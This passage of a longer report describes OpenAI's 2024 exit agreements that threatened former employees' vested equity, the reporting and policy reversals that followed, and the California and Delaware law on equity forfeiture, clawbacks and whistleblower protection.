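Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts cancelled the vested equity units of anyone who resigned without signing its exit agreement, which barred signatories from ever criticising the company. People who resigned had already accepted the loss of their unvested equity, so the terms put pressure on what they said after leaving. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the exit papers that May, along with parts of the agreement that governed staff units.

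### More than a release of claims

Staff held their units through a holding company called Aestas. Its agreement required leavers to sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days. A new employee who noticed that clause had little reason to expect more than a promise not to sue, but the agreement also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide what else to put in it.

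After a resignation, OpenAI sent a letter declaring the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company, which started the 60-day period. The release included a promise not to sue over anything from unpaid bonuses to discrimination and the treatment of whistleblowers. It also barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation.

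This nondisparagement clause had no end date and no general exception for true statements. It protected OpenAI's officers, employees and shareholders as well as the company, and OpenAI promised nothing similar in return. Departing employees could still use legal rights that no contract can remove and obey court orders, but they had to tell OpenAI's personnel department promptly about any such order.

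A separate clause made the terms secret, so a leaver who had gone quiet could not safely explain why. The leaver could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of those people repeated them. Piper's first report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, went further, saying that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it.

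Employers that want promises like these often pay severance for them. OpenAI offered only the units that the leaver had already earned, and a leaver who refused to sign would lose them after 60 days. Even after signing, a leaver could lose the units at any later date by speaking. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take them back and claim damages and legal fees.

| Term | Where it appeared | When an employee could read it |
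|---|---|---|
| Sign a release within 60 days or lose vested units | Grant agreement and holding company agreement | On receiving units |
| OpenAI may buy back a leaver's units | Holding company agreement | On receiving units |
| OpenAI decides who may sell in a tender offer | Holding company agreement | On receiving units |
| Never disparage OpenAI | Release | On leaving |
| Keep the release's terms secret | Release | On leaving |
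| Return the units after a breach | Release | On leaving |
| Sign within seven days | Release | On leaving |

Even the terms in the upper part of the table were easy to miss. The 60-day rule is on page 51 of the April 2023 holding company agreement, and a company that Altman ran signed that version for staff under a power of attorney.

OpenAI could remove a holder who harmed its interests, even one who had signed the release. It could cancel the holder's units from the date of the conduct it objected to, and the holder then had to return any profits distributed to them since that date. The text required one of several listed grounds for removal, whereas Vox described OpenAI as able to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. But OpenAI decided for itself whether harm to its interests had occurred.

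### Seven days to sign

The release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. The holding company agreement still allowed 60 days, but OpenAI did not have to accept any release except its own. An employee who missed the seven-day deadline depended on OpenAI to issue the papers again.

Vox found the seven-day limit in two of the cases it reviewed. One employee asked for another week to examine the papers, and a company representative replied by email that the release required a signature within seven days. When another employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

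Most people signed, according to Vox. One who refused and hired a lawyer then received different papers, without the threat to cancel his vested units. Under the new terms, if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale that OpenAI arranged while it was private. He would have kept his units with no practical way to sell them.

His case shows that the seven-day deadline was not always final, since OpenAI sent new papers after he refused the old ones. Other departing employees could not know this, because anyone who negotiated and then signed also promised to keep the terms secret.

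### From the first report to the release of former staff

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, announced their departures in mid-May 2024. Piper (2024) revealed the exit agreement on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign.

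Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He acknowledged that the company's earlier exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He mentioned only the exit papers, but the 60-day rule was also in the grant agreements and the holding company agreement, so rewriting the exit papers would not have removed it.

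On 22 May Vox published a second report, which included copies of documents with executives' names and signatures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and other executives answered questions from staff at a meeting that day. By that evening OpenAI had promised to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release most of the people already bound by them.

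On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce nonsolicitation terms, which stop leavers from recruiting former colleagues, or nondisparagement terms. Nondisparagement agreements that bound both sides were an exception, so people who had negotiated one, most likely senior staff, still could not criticise the company.

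Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. A few of them publicly confirmed receiving the memo, including Andrew Carr, whose copy appeared in Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024).

Outsiders cannot tell from such confirmations how many people remained bound. Someone who stayed silent might have had a mutual agreement and not been free to say so, or might have been released from a standard one and preferred not to discuss it.

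### Who knew

OpenAI's leaders described the threat to vested equity as an oversight. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took responsibility for the delay: "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me". Altman said he had not known about the provision.

Critics pointed to the signatures on the documents. Altman had signed the holding company agreement in April 2023. The exit letter, which bore the names of Kwon and the head of personnel, Diane Yoon, stated plainly that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Gizmodo read the documents as suggesting that Altman did know about the terms.

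Altman's signature proves that he approved an agreement containing the threat, but he may have signed the long document, prepared by lawyers, without reading page 51. He signed three times, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

It is harder to believe that the people who handled departures did not know about the threat. The exit letter was short, and company representatives repeated the threat in emails. Someone at OpenAI wrote that sentence and others used it to pressure departing employees, even if an executive may have signed the standard letter without reading each copy. Vox could not establish who had authorised the later threat to exclude a departing employee from tender offers. It dates one of the emails only to that spring,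 so it is unclear whether the pressure continued after the month in which Kwon said the team had caught the problem.

Later reporting on Altman's candour does not settle whether his denial was true. Fortune (2025), covering a report on OpenAI's leadership, reported that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had questioned his suitability as chief executive. Their doubts may make his denial less convincing to readers, but they did not concern the exit papers.

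### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign the release because he wanted to be free to criticise the company later, although he did not yet know what he would want to say. He thought he was giving up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

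On the logarithmic measure used earlier, losing 85% of one's wealth is a loss of ln(100/15), or about 1.9. A person with those preferences would refuse to sign only if they valued the freedom to speak as much as a nearly sevenfold increase in their remaining wealth. Counting future earnings would make the loss smaller, but few people would have given up that much for the right to make criticisms they had not yet thought of.

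After refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined. He could give his opinion of OpenAI's conduct but could not reveal its secrets.

Kokotajlo's account and OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled vested equity can both be true, although they seemed to conflict. He left in April, so his 60 days to sign had not run out when Vox published its first report on 17 May. In the memo, OpenAI then promised former staff that they would keep their units even if they had not signed. Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity when he decided not to sign, but he appears to have kept it because of the publicity that followed.

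The memo may have been worth a great deal to anyone in his position. OpenAI was valued at a little over $80 billion at the time and at $500 billion by October 2025. Each unit rose less than the company's valuation because OpenAI issued new shares in between, but a former employee whose units OpenAI had cancelled in 2024 would still have missed a several-fold rise in their value.

OpenAI also said that it had never taken vested equity away "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If so, at least a few former employees had refused to sign and kept their units. Under the holding company agreement, those units should have been cancelled automatically after 60 days, so OpenAI must have chosen not to apply its own rule. OpenAI did not say how many people this covered or whether it had told them their equity was safe.

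### Control over who could sell

OpenAI promised not to cancel units, but it still controlled their sale. By June 2024 it had held three rounds of tender offers, in mid-2021, in spring 2023 and over the following winter. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that former employees typically sold months after current ones and, in at least two rounds, were limited to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees.

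At those limits, and if the price stayed the same, a former employee with $10 million in vested units would have needed five rounds to sell what a current employee could sell in one. OpenAI aimed to hold about one round a year but did not guarantee it.

Former staff who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender offers and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to a buyer it had approved. OpenAI said the law required it to give every seller in a tender offer the same information, which had included detailed accounts and unannounced dealings with Microsoft. It said it handled other former staff separately to avoid delaying sales by current employees, and to see how much those employees wanted to sell before it set terms for people who had left.

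A company has good reason not to send its accounts to a competitor's staff, but that does not explain why a former employee who had gone to a university had a limit one-fifth as high as a current employee's. It also does not explain why OpenAI required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", which gave it room to exclude a critic.

A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had offered all eligible current and former employees a chance to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. The statement did not address the limits or the timing, and OpenAI decided who was eligible.

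In the earlier formula for the cost of leaving, the threat to cancel units raises *p*, the chance of losing them. Exclusion from sales raises *d*, the fraction of their value that a leaver loses by being unable to sell. In 2024 OpenAI had no plans to list and was too expensive for most buyers to acquire. A leaver who expected never to be able to sell would have put *d* close to 1, so exclusion would have cost them almost as much as cancellation. OpenAI could therefore keep most of its power over former staff even if it promised never to cancel anyone's equity.

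Some former employees also worried that OpenAI could force them to sell back their units for nothing. OpenAI would pay "fair market value", but staff had reported this value to the tax authorities as $0 each time they received units. That figure was weak evidence of what a buyback would pay years later, because it was the value on the day of the grant, when a unit was a claim only on profits that OpenAI had yet to make. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

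Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but was far from the only private company to do so. Unlike most of those companies, OpenAI had just apologised for threatening its former employees' vested equity.

OpenAI changed its rules later that month. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), the company gave current and former staff the same sales limit, allowed people who worked for competitors to take part in sales, and promised not to enforce the buyback clause. Current employees would still have priority when staff offered more units than investors wanted to buy.

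That priority could restore part of the old difference, since OpenAI guaranteed each former employee only $2 million of sales in late 2024. The change was still substantial. Fortune (2024) noted that even Dario Amodei and other Anthropic leaders might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they held. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) describes a 2025 sale in which former staff were again among the sellers.

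OpenAI took longer to resolve whether former employees could donate their equity to charity. It had sometimes held "donation rounds" in which current employees could give away vested equity, and it had indicated that it would probably exclude former employees. The June document did not mention these rounds. Field reports in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that OpenAI later opened donations to both groups after years of complaints. Until then, someone who had joined to fund good causes had a further reason not to resign.

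### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' letters

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former AI company staff, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter calling for the right to warn the public about AI's risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the group also accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics to keep workers quiet.

In July it emerged that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment agreements, severance agreements and nondisclosure terms. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter to the SEC's chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. The letter asked the agency to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff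 from speaking about the risks of its technology.

The published release partly supports OpenAI on this point. Several clauses let departing employees give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations. But those employees also gave up any money an agency might recover from OpenAI on their behalf, which removed a financial reason to report. The release covers only people who left, so it doesn't show what the company's other agreements allowed. Whether the terms broke the SEC's rules is a legal question.

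OpenAI replied that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms from its departure process. It also said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with national and local authorities, according to the Press Herald (2024).

Brian Schatz and four other senators sought firmer commitments from Altman in a letter of 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements, and to remove any other term that could penalise people for raising concerns in public, such as exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI had announced equal sales limits a month earlier, but such limits do not stop a company from excluding a particular critic.

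Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote on 1 August to request copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and how often it had agreed. The number of requests would have shown whether staff felt they needed the company's consent, which the wording of a contract cannot show. A week later, Warren and Trahan (2024) sent their own questions about how OpenAI protected whistleblowers.

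Senator Chuck Grassley later proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. His office argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged AI staff from going to the government, and announced that 22 groups supported the bill.

Lawsuits are unlikely to provide further evidence of how OpenAI used the release, which required disputes to go to private arbitration in San Francisco. Each side would pay half the arbitrator's fees, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. A former employee who challenged the terms would have risked a large bill, and the case would probably have left no public judgment.

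### How an unused threat keeps people quiet

OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity may be accurate, but the threat to do so could still have had an effect. If every departing employee signs and stays quiet, the company has nobody to punish, so its record doesn't show whether it would have carried out the threat.

Suppose a leaver has $3 million in vested units and $500,000 in other wealth, and sees a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel the units if they refused to sign. The expected loss is $300,000. On the logarithmic measure, the risk is as bad as a certain loss of about $620,000, because cancellation would take most of the leaver's wealth. A leaver who valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI at $500,000 would therefore sign.

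Even so, the exit papers suppressed less criticism than the number of signatures suggests. Many leavers had nothing harsh to say, or wanted to stay on good terms with former colleagues, and gave up little by signing. The open letter appeared less than two weeks after the memo released most former staff. That timing is only weak evidence that the threat had held some of them back, because the scandal had also given critics a large audience and a new grievance.

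Secrecy let OpenAI threaten departing staff without the loss of trust that openly cancelling a critic's shares would cause among other staff. As long as departing staff could not discuss the release, current staff and recruits had little chance to learn how it worked and kept treating vested units as their own.

That changed when the papers became public, although OpenAI had not cancelled anyone's units. In late May a former employee who did not yet feel safe from retaliation wrote to ask the company whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. In June another employee resigned and told colleagues on the company's internal chat that he had been shocked and angry to learn of the terms. After hearing the leaders' explanations, he wrote, "my trust in them has been completely broken".

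## What the law lets a company do with a leaver's equity

OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity before any court ruled on it, so lawyers can judge it only from statutes and from cases about other companies. The laws of California and Delaware matter most. Most frontier AI staff work in California, where the law protects earned pay and the freedom to change jobs. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts usually enforce whatever the parties signed. Both states' laws are often relevant to a San Francisco researcher's equity grant.

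### Unvested equity

A company may normally keep the unvested shares of someone who resigns. The leading California case is *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), decided by the state's Supreme Court. David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay in company stock at a 25% discount. The stock took two years to vest, and when he resigned in March 1996 he lost 82 unvested shares and the salary that had paid for them. He accepted losing the shares but wanted the salary back.

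California's Labor Code requires an employer to pay all earned wages immediately on dismissal, or within 72 hours of a resignation, and employees cannot waive that right by private agreement. The court agreed that the restricted stock was a form of wages. But it held that an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, and Schachter had not stayed the required two years. He also argued that the stock should vest day by day, as holiday pay does in California. The court replied that holiday pay rewards past work, while the stock plan was meant to persuade people to stay.

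An AI researcher who resigns has a weaker claim than Schachter did, because Schachter had given up part of his salary for the shares. Most AI companies grant equity on top of salary.

The law is less clear when the company dismisses the employee. The court noted that an employee dismissed without valid cause before completing the terms of a bonus may be entitled to at least a proportionate share. Citigroup's plan gave such employees their salary money back without interest. A company would reply that its grant stops vesting on any departure. The employee's case would be strongest if the company had dismissed them to stop shares from vesting or to punish a legally protected report.

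### Vested equity and the 2024 terms

The reasoning that defeated Schachter helps people whose shares have vested, because they have met the condition and so earned the pay. Section 221 of the Labor Code forbids employers to take back wages they have paid, and Section 206.5 forbids them to demand a release of wage claims before paying the wages due. If vested units count as wages, OpenAI's rule that leavers must sign a release or lose them looks unlawful in California.

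A company could argue that the units were not fully earned until the leaver signed a release. The Supreme Court of California has said that a plan's terms determine who is eligible for incentive pay. But the condition in Schachter's plan was two more years of work, so the court had no reason to decide whether a company could make earned pay depend on signing a release.

It is also uncertain whether every kind of equity counts as wages. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), the federal appeals court that covers California held that stock options are not wages. The state's supreme court later took a broader view of restricted stock in Schachter's case. OpenAI's profit participation units do not closely resemble either stock options or restricted stock.

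Much of the disagreement in 2024 was about contract law. A new promise generally binds someone only if they receive something new in return. Staff had agreed only to sign a general release, and a lifelong promise not to criticise the company goes well beyond what that term ordinarily means. Since leavers already owned their vested units, letting them keep the units was arguably not payment for the extra promise. An employer can change the future terms of staff who stay, because they accept the change by continuing to work, but leavers cannot accept a change that way.

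The argument for OpenAI was that staff had agreed from the start to sign a release in a form acceptable to the company, and had received their units in exchange for that promise. A company could also strengthen its position by offering something extra, such as its own promise not to disparage the leaver. But Delaware law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and a judge might find that OpenAI had applied a routine clause too broadly.

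A side issue in the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024) gives OpenAI's argument some support. Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, withheld a payment from a former partner, Brad Ainslie, because he would not sign a release. The trial court ruled for the firm on that point, and Ainslie did not appeal it. But the release covered legal claims and debts, and the Supreme Court does not mention any new promise to stay silent in it.

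According to the same opinion, Delaware lets partnership and limited liability company agreements include penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary commercial contract could not. OpenAI's staff held their units through a limited liability company, so this rule could have helped OpenAI in 2024. The rule would not apply in the same way to the ordinary stock that staff hold now.

OpenAI had also spread its terms over several contracts, which can itself cause a dispute. *Chancery Addresses Claims Based on Overlapping LLC Agreement and Employment Agreement* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2026) describes a May 2026 ruling on which of two overlapping agreements controlled an alleged forfeiture of equity, and calls the issue recurring.

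A California employee who refused to sign in 2024 probably had a good claim to keep their vested units, provided a court applied California law. Someone who had signed was in a worse position because they would have had to persuade a judge or arbitrator to undo the agreement.

Buying back a leaver's equity at fair market value is much safer for a company than cancelling it, because the leaver receives what the equity is currently worth. Any dispute would then be about the price. A forced sale at $0 has the same effect as cancellation, and a court would probably treat it that way.

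A company may take even less legal risk by excluding leavers from share sales. Wage law protects what an employee has earned, but it does not require the employer to find a buyer for it. American securities law does not generally require a private company to include every shareholder in a tender offer. Exclusion could still be illegal if the company used it to punish someone for making a legally protected report.

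### Leaving for a competitor

In the main dispute in *Cantor Fitzgerald*, six partners left in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. The firm owed them deferred payments in instalments over four years, but their agreement cancelled any instalment that fell due after they began to compete. Their individual losses ranged from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million.

The trial court treated this clause like a non-compete, a promise not to work for a rival, which Delaware judges enforce only if it is reasonable. It found four years too long. The Supreme Court of Delaware reversed in January 2024. It reasoned that a non-compete can deprive people of their livelihood, whereas these partners could work wherever they liked and had only agreed to forfeit money if they joined a rival. Lawyers call this the employee choice doctrine. It allows exceptions for problems such as bad faith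 and unconscionability, meaning extreme unfairness.

In December, the Supreme Court of Delaware extended that ruling beyond wealthy partners who had not yet received their money, applying it to restricted stock units in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024). Rutledge managed a plant for a car-parts company on a salary of $109,000. Under his grants, he had to return his shares, or the proceeds from any he had sold, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one within that period, in 2021, and LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

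The Delaware judges were answering questions from a federal appeals court and did not decide whether Rutledge had to pay. They said it made no difference in principle that he had already received the money. They left open whether a court should test a clawback for reasonableness if it was so long and harsh that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice. The appeals court then sent the case back to the trial court, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Is an Employee Choice State*.

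If an AI company's grants contained LKQ's clause, a researcher who sold $8 million of shares and then joined a rival could have to repay the full $8 million under Delaware law. A highly paid researcher would also find it harder than a plant manager to claim to be unsophisticated.

Two rulings from February 2026 show the doctrine's limits. In the first, a company dismissed an employee whom it accused of starting a competing business, and the employee automatically forfeited both vested and unvested units. The employee argued that the promises made in exchange for those units had lapsed with them. The Delaware court disagreed because the test is whether the employee received something of value when the contract was made, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Rules Restrictive Covenants Survive Forfeiture* (2026) explains. A company can therefore take back the equity and still try to enforce the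 promises.

The second ruling went against the employer. A company sought damages from former staff for breaking their non-competes, and asked the courts to treat those clauses as leniently as forfeiture clauses. The courts refused and tested the non-competes for reasonableness as usual, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court* (2026). A company must therefore show that a ban on joining a rival is reasonable, but it generally need not show this for a clause that takes away leavers' shares if they join one.

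California law voids almost any contract that restrains a person from lawful work, as Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains. Delaware's Supreme Court listed California among the states that treat forfeiture for competing as such a restraint. The *Bajorek* ruling had let IBM pursue a California employee's option gains after he joined a competitor, but the California Supreme Court rejected *Bajorek*'s narrow reading of the state's rule in 2008.

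The outcome may therefore depend on which state's law applies. Companies often choose Delaware law in their contracts, but a California court need not accept that. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a federal court in California applied California law to a former chief executive despite a Delaware clause, and threw out his non-compete. The National Law Review reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery has done much the same, relying on section 925 of California's Labor Code. That section lets people who live and work in California reject another state's law if their employer imposed it as a condition of the job.

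Section 925 does not protect an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate the choice of law. A sought-after researcher who hires a lawyer to improve an offer could therefore end up with less protection than a colleague who signed the standard form.

Companies also take a risk if they try to enforce a void restraint. Since 2024, an employer that does so in California commits a civil violation and may owe damages and legal fees. Seyfarth Shaw's *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026) describes how BioSkryb sued a former employee over such covenants and later dropped its claims, but still had to defend his counterclaim.

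### Silence in exchange for equity

California's rule on restraints of work does little for someone who wants to criticise a former employer without joining a rival. Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement also penalised partners who disparaged the firm to the media, but the Supreme Court of Delaware ruled only on competition. A company could argue that the threat of forfeiture leaves people as free to speak as to compete. But one of the court's reasons was that the forfeiture did not deprive the public of anyone's services, and a clause that buys silence does deprive the public of information.

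Critics therefore depend on narrower laws, each protecting certain disclosures. The last one in the table is still a bill.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| National Labor Relations Act | Staff other than managers and supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, the labour board and often the public |
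| California's Silenced No More Act | Employees and leavers | Workplace conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful | Anyone |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the gravest AI safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | State and federal authorities, and certain people in the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former staff, and contractors | AI security flaws and violations | Government and supervisors |

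SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a secrecy agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made leavers give up any whistleblower award.

The waiver in OpenAI's 2024 release covered money that an agency recovered for the leaver. The SEC pays whistleblowers from its own fund, so OpenAI could have argued that the waiver did not cover those awards, though a leaver might easily have thought it did. The SEC's whistleblower rule covers only securities law. A company may break that law by misleading investors about its safety record, but probably not by openly building a dangerous model.

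Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer could break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad secrecy and nondisparagement clauses. Many senior researchers supervise others, so the law does not protect them. The board's policy also tends to change with the president. Fisher Phillips' *California Legislature Passes Law Banning Stay-or-Pay Provisions* notes that the board's acting general counsel withdrew an earlier memo against bonus-repayment terms in February 2025.

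California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, goes further because it protects statements to the press and the public. A separation agreement cannot stop people from discussing workplace conduct that they have reason to believe is unlawful, and a nondisparagement clause must say so. The employer must also tell leavers that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI gave leavers seven days, which would ordinarily include five business days, so its deadline may have been lawful even if its nondisparagement clause was not.

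The act does not help someone who thinks their employer is behaving lawfully but recklessly. Many of the researchers who have resigned over AI risk make that complaint.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

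It also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. It protects reports to officials and to some people inside the company, but not interviews with journalists. How far it helps someone who has already left is unclear.

The federal bill would cover more people. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that it includes former employees and independent contractors, who would need to show only that they acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law. Staff who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* notes that nuclear and airline workers already have protections specific to their industries.

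Senators of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) recorded no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Repayment of bonuses

California has also restricted "stay-or-pay" terms, under which people who resign owe their employer money. The original law, AB 692, took effect on 1 January 2026, but on 30 September the governor signed an amending law that suspended it for all of 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1697*, 2026). The ban now applies only to contracts made from 1 January 2027, and claims under the original version for 2026 are moot.

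From then on, an employment contract may not require a worker to pay a debt, penalty or fee because the job has ended. A worker can sue for actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The exceptions include some tuition costs, approved apprenticeships, home loans and advances of up to 40 hours of paid leave.

For AI staff, the most important exception covers bonuses that are not tied to specific job performance. The employer can still recover one if it meets all of these conditions:

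- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement, and the worker has at least five business days to consult a lawyer about it.
- The amount owed falls in proportion to the time served, carries no interest and ends within two years of the payment.
- The worker could have chosen to receive the bonus at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay.
- The worker chose to leave, or the employer dismissed them for misconduct.

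The original law limited this exception to payments made at the start of a job, according to A&O Shearman's *AB 692*. The amended text has no such limit, so the exception can also cover retention bonuses for existing staff. Under a contract made in 2027, the engineer in the first example, who left halfway through the promised twelve months, would have to repay at most $30,000 of the $60,000 bonus.

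In *California's TRAP Reset*, Rosenquist warns employers that workers may still use other laws to challenge contracts made in 2026. She also asks whether a 2026 agreement amended after the new date would count as a new contract.

Proskauer's *New Restrictions on California's Stay-or-Pay Provisions Require Employers to Review Repayment Agreements* (2026) says it is unclear whether AB 692's ban covers equity grants with forfeiture or clawback terms. A&O Shearman expects little effect on unvested equity, because of Schachter's case, but thinks the ban could apply to vested equity that people lose because they leave. The firm also sees some risk for repurchase rights triggered by a departure and for clawbacks based on what people do afterwards.

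If courts read the ban that broadly, a 2027 grant with OpenAI's old cancellation clause would be void as a restraint on work. Earlier grants would remain outside the ban. An employee with several refresh grants could then be protected for the newest but not the oldest, which is usually the most valuable.

### Clawback at listed companies

Anthropic's listing brought it under SEC Rule 10D-1, a federal clawback rule that is less of a threat to researchers than it sounds, because it covers only current and former executive officers. When a company listed on an American stock exchange corrects a material error in its accounts, it must recover certain excess pay those officers received in the three financial years before it had to restate. This applies even if the officer did nothing wrong.

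The rule applies only to pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it doesn't cover shares that vest simply because someone stayed in the job. If a $2 million bonus would have been $1.5 million under the corrected accounts, the executive must return $500,000.

There are therefore two reasons why the rule doesn't apply to a researcher who resigns, unless they ran a major part of the business or made policy for the whole company. Listed companies can still write wider clawback policies, for example to cover misconduct. Those policies depend on the contract and on state law, just as a private company's terms do.

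### A resignation in San Francisco

Suppose a researcher lives and works in San Francisco for a company incorporated in Delaware. She has $1 million in vested shares, $1 million in unvested shares, and $300,000 in cash from an earlier share sale. She resigns in December 2026, six months after receiving a $60,000 bonus under a 2026 contract that requires her to repay all of it if she leaves within a year. She refuses to sign any exit papers and publishes an article calling the company reckless, but she reveals no secrets and does not join a competitor.

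She loses the $1 million in unvested shares. She may also have to repay the whole $60,000, because the new limits do not apply to her contract. She could try to challenge the repayment on other grounds.

Her $300,000 is safe under ordinary grant terms. A clause like LKQ's would not apply, because she has not joined a competitor. The SEC's clawback rule does not cover her either. She can report possible securities violations to the SEC regardless of her contract. She has not signed exit papers, so she has made no new promise to stay silent, but she is still bound by the confidentiality agreement from her first day.

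Whether she keeps her $1 million in vested shares depends on her grant. Under ordinary terms, she does. If the grant lets the company cancel the shares of anyone who harms its interests, she would argue in California that the shares were earned wages. The company would argue that Delaware law applies and that she is bound by what she signed. She probably has the better case if section 925 protects her, but no ruling discussed here settles whether a company can cancel vested equity because of criticism. If the company is private, it may also exclude her from its next tender offer, and she would have little legal recourse.

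It matters who would have to sue. A private company that keeps its own share register can mark a leaver's shares as cancelled, and she must then go to court or arbitration to get them back. If the company is listed and the shares are already in her brokerage account, or if she has sold them, the company must bring the case.

Such cases can take many years. Schachter resigned in 1996, sued in 1998 and lost in 2009. The Cantor Fitzgerald partners sued about three years after they left, won in the trial court in 2023 and lost on appeal in 2024. Rutledge resigned in 2021, and his case was still unresolved after the Delaware ruling at the end of 2024.

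Delay and expense let a clause deter people even if it would probably fail in court. Suppose the researcher's lawyer gives her an 80% chance of winning and expects the case to cost $200,000, which she could not recover. If the company does cancel her shares, her expected loss is

20% × $1 million + $200,000 = $400,000.

A clause that is probably void would still cost her 40% of her vested equity on average, and she might be unable to sell any of it for years. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company will cancel the shares, publishing the article has an expected cost of $100,000. Someone with only a mild criticism may well keep quiet.

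The company also has a reason to avoid court: if it lost, every other employee with the same clause would learn they could ignore it. The company may therefore prefer to settle privately with anyone who hires a lawyer and keep the clause in its standard contract for everyone else.

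## What a classified national project would do to staff equity

No government has yet brought frontier AI staff into a classified national project, so the evidence consists of proposals, existing rules and comparisons with smaller schemes. The effect on equity would depend mainly on who employs the researchers. They could stay at their company and work under a government contract, they could become federal employees, or the government could take over their company.

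### Proposals for a national project

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known proposal for a classified national project in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) under government leadership, while Congress spends trillions on chips and power. He argues that a start-up cannot defend itself against all-out espionage. A merger would bring together staff who hold OpenAI stock, Anthropic stock and Alphabet shares, and someone would have to decide what happened to each grant.

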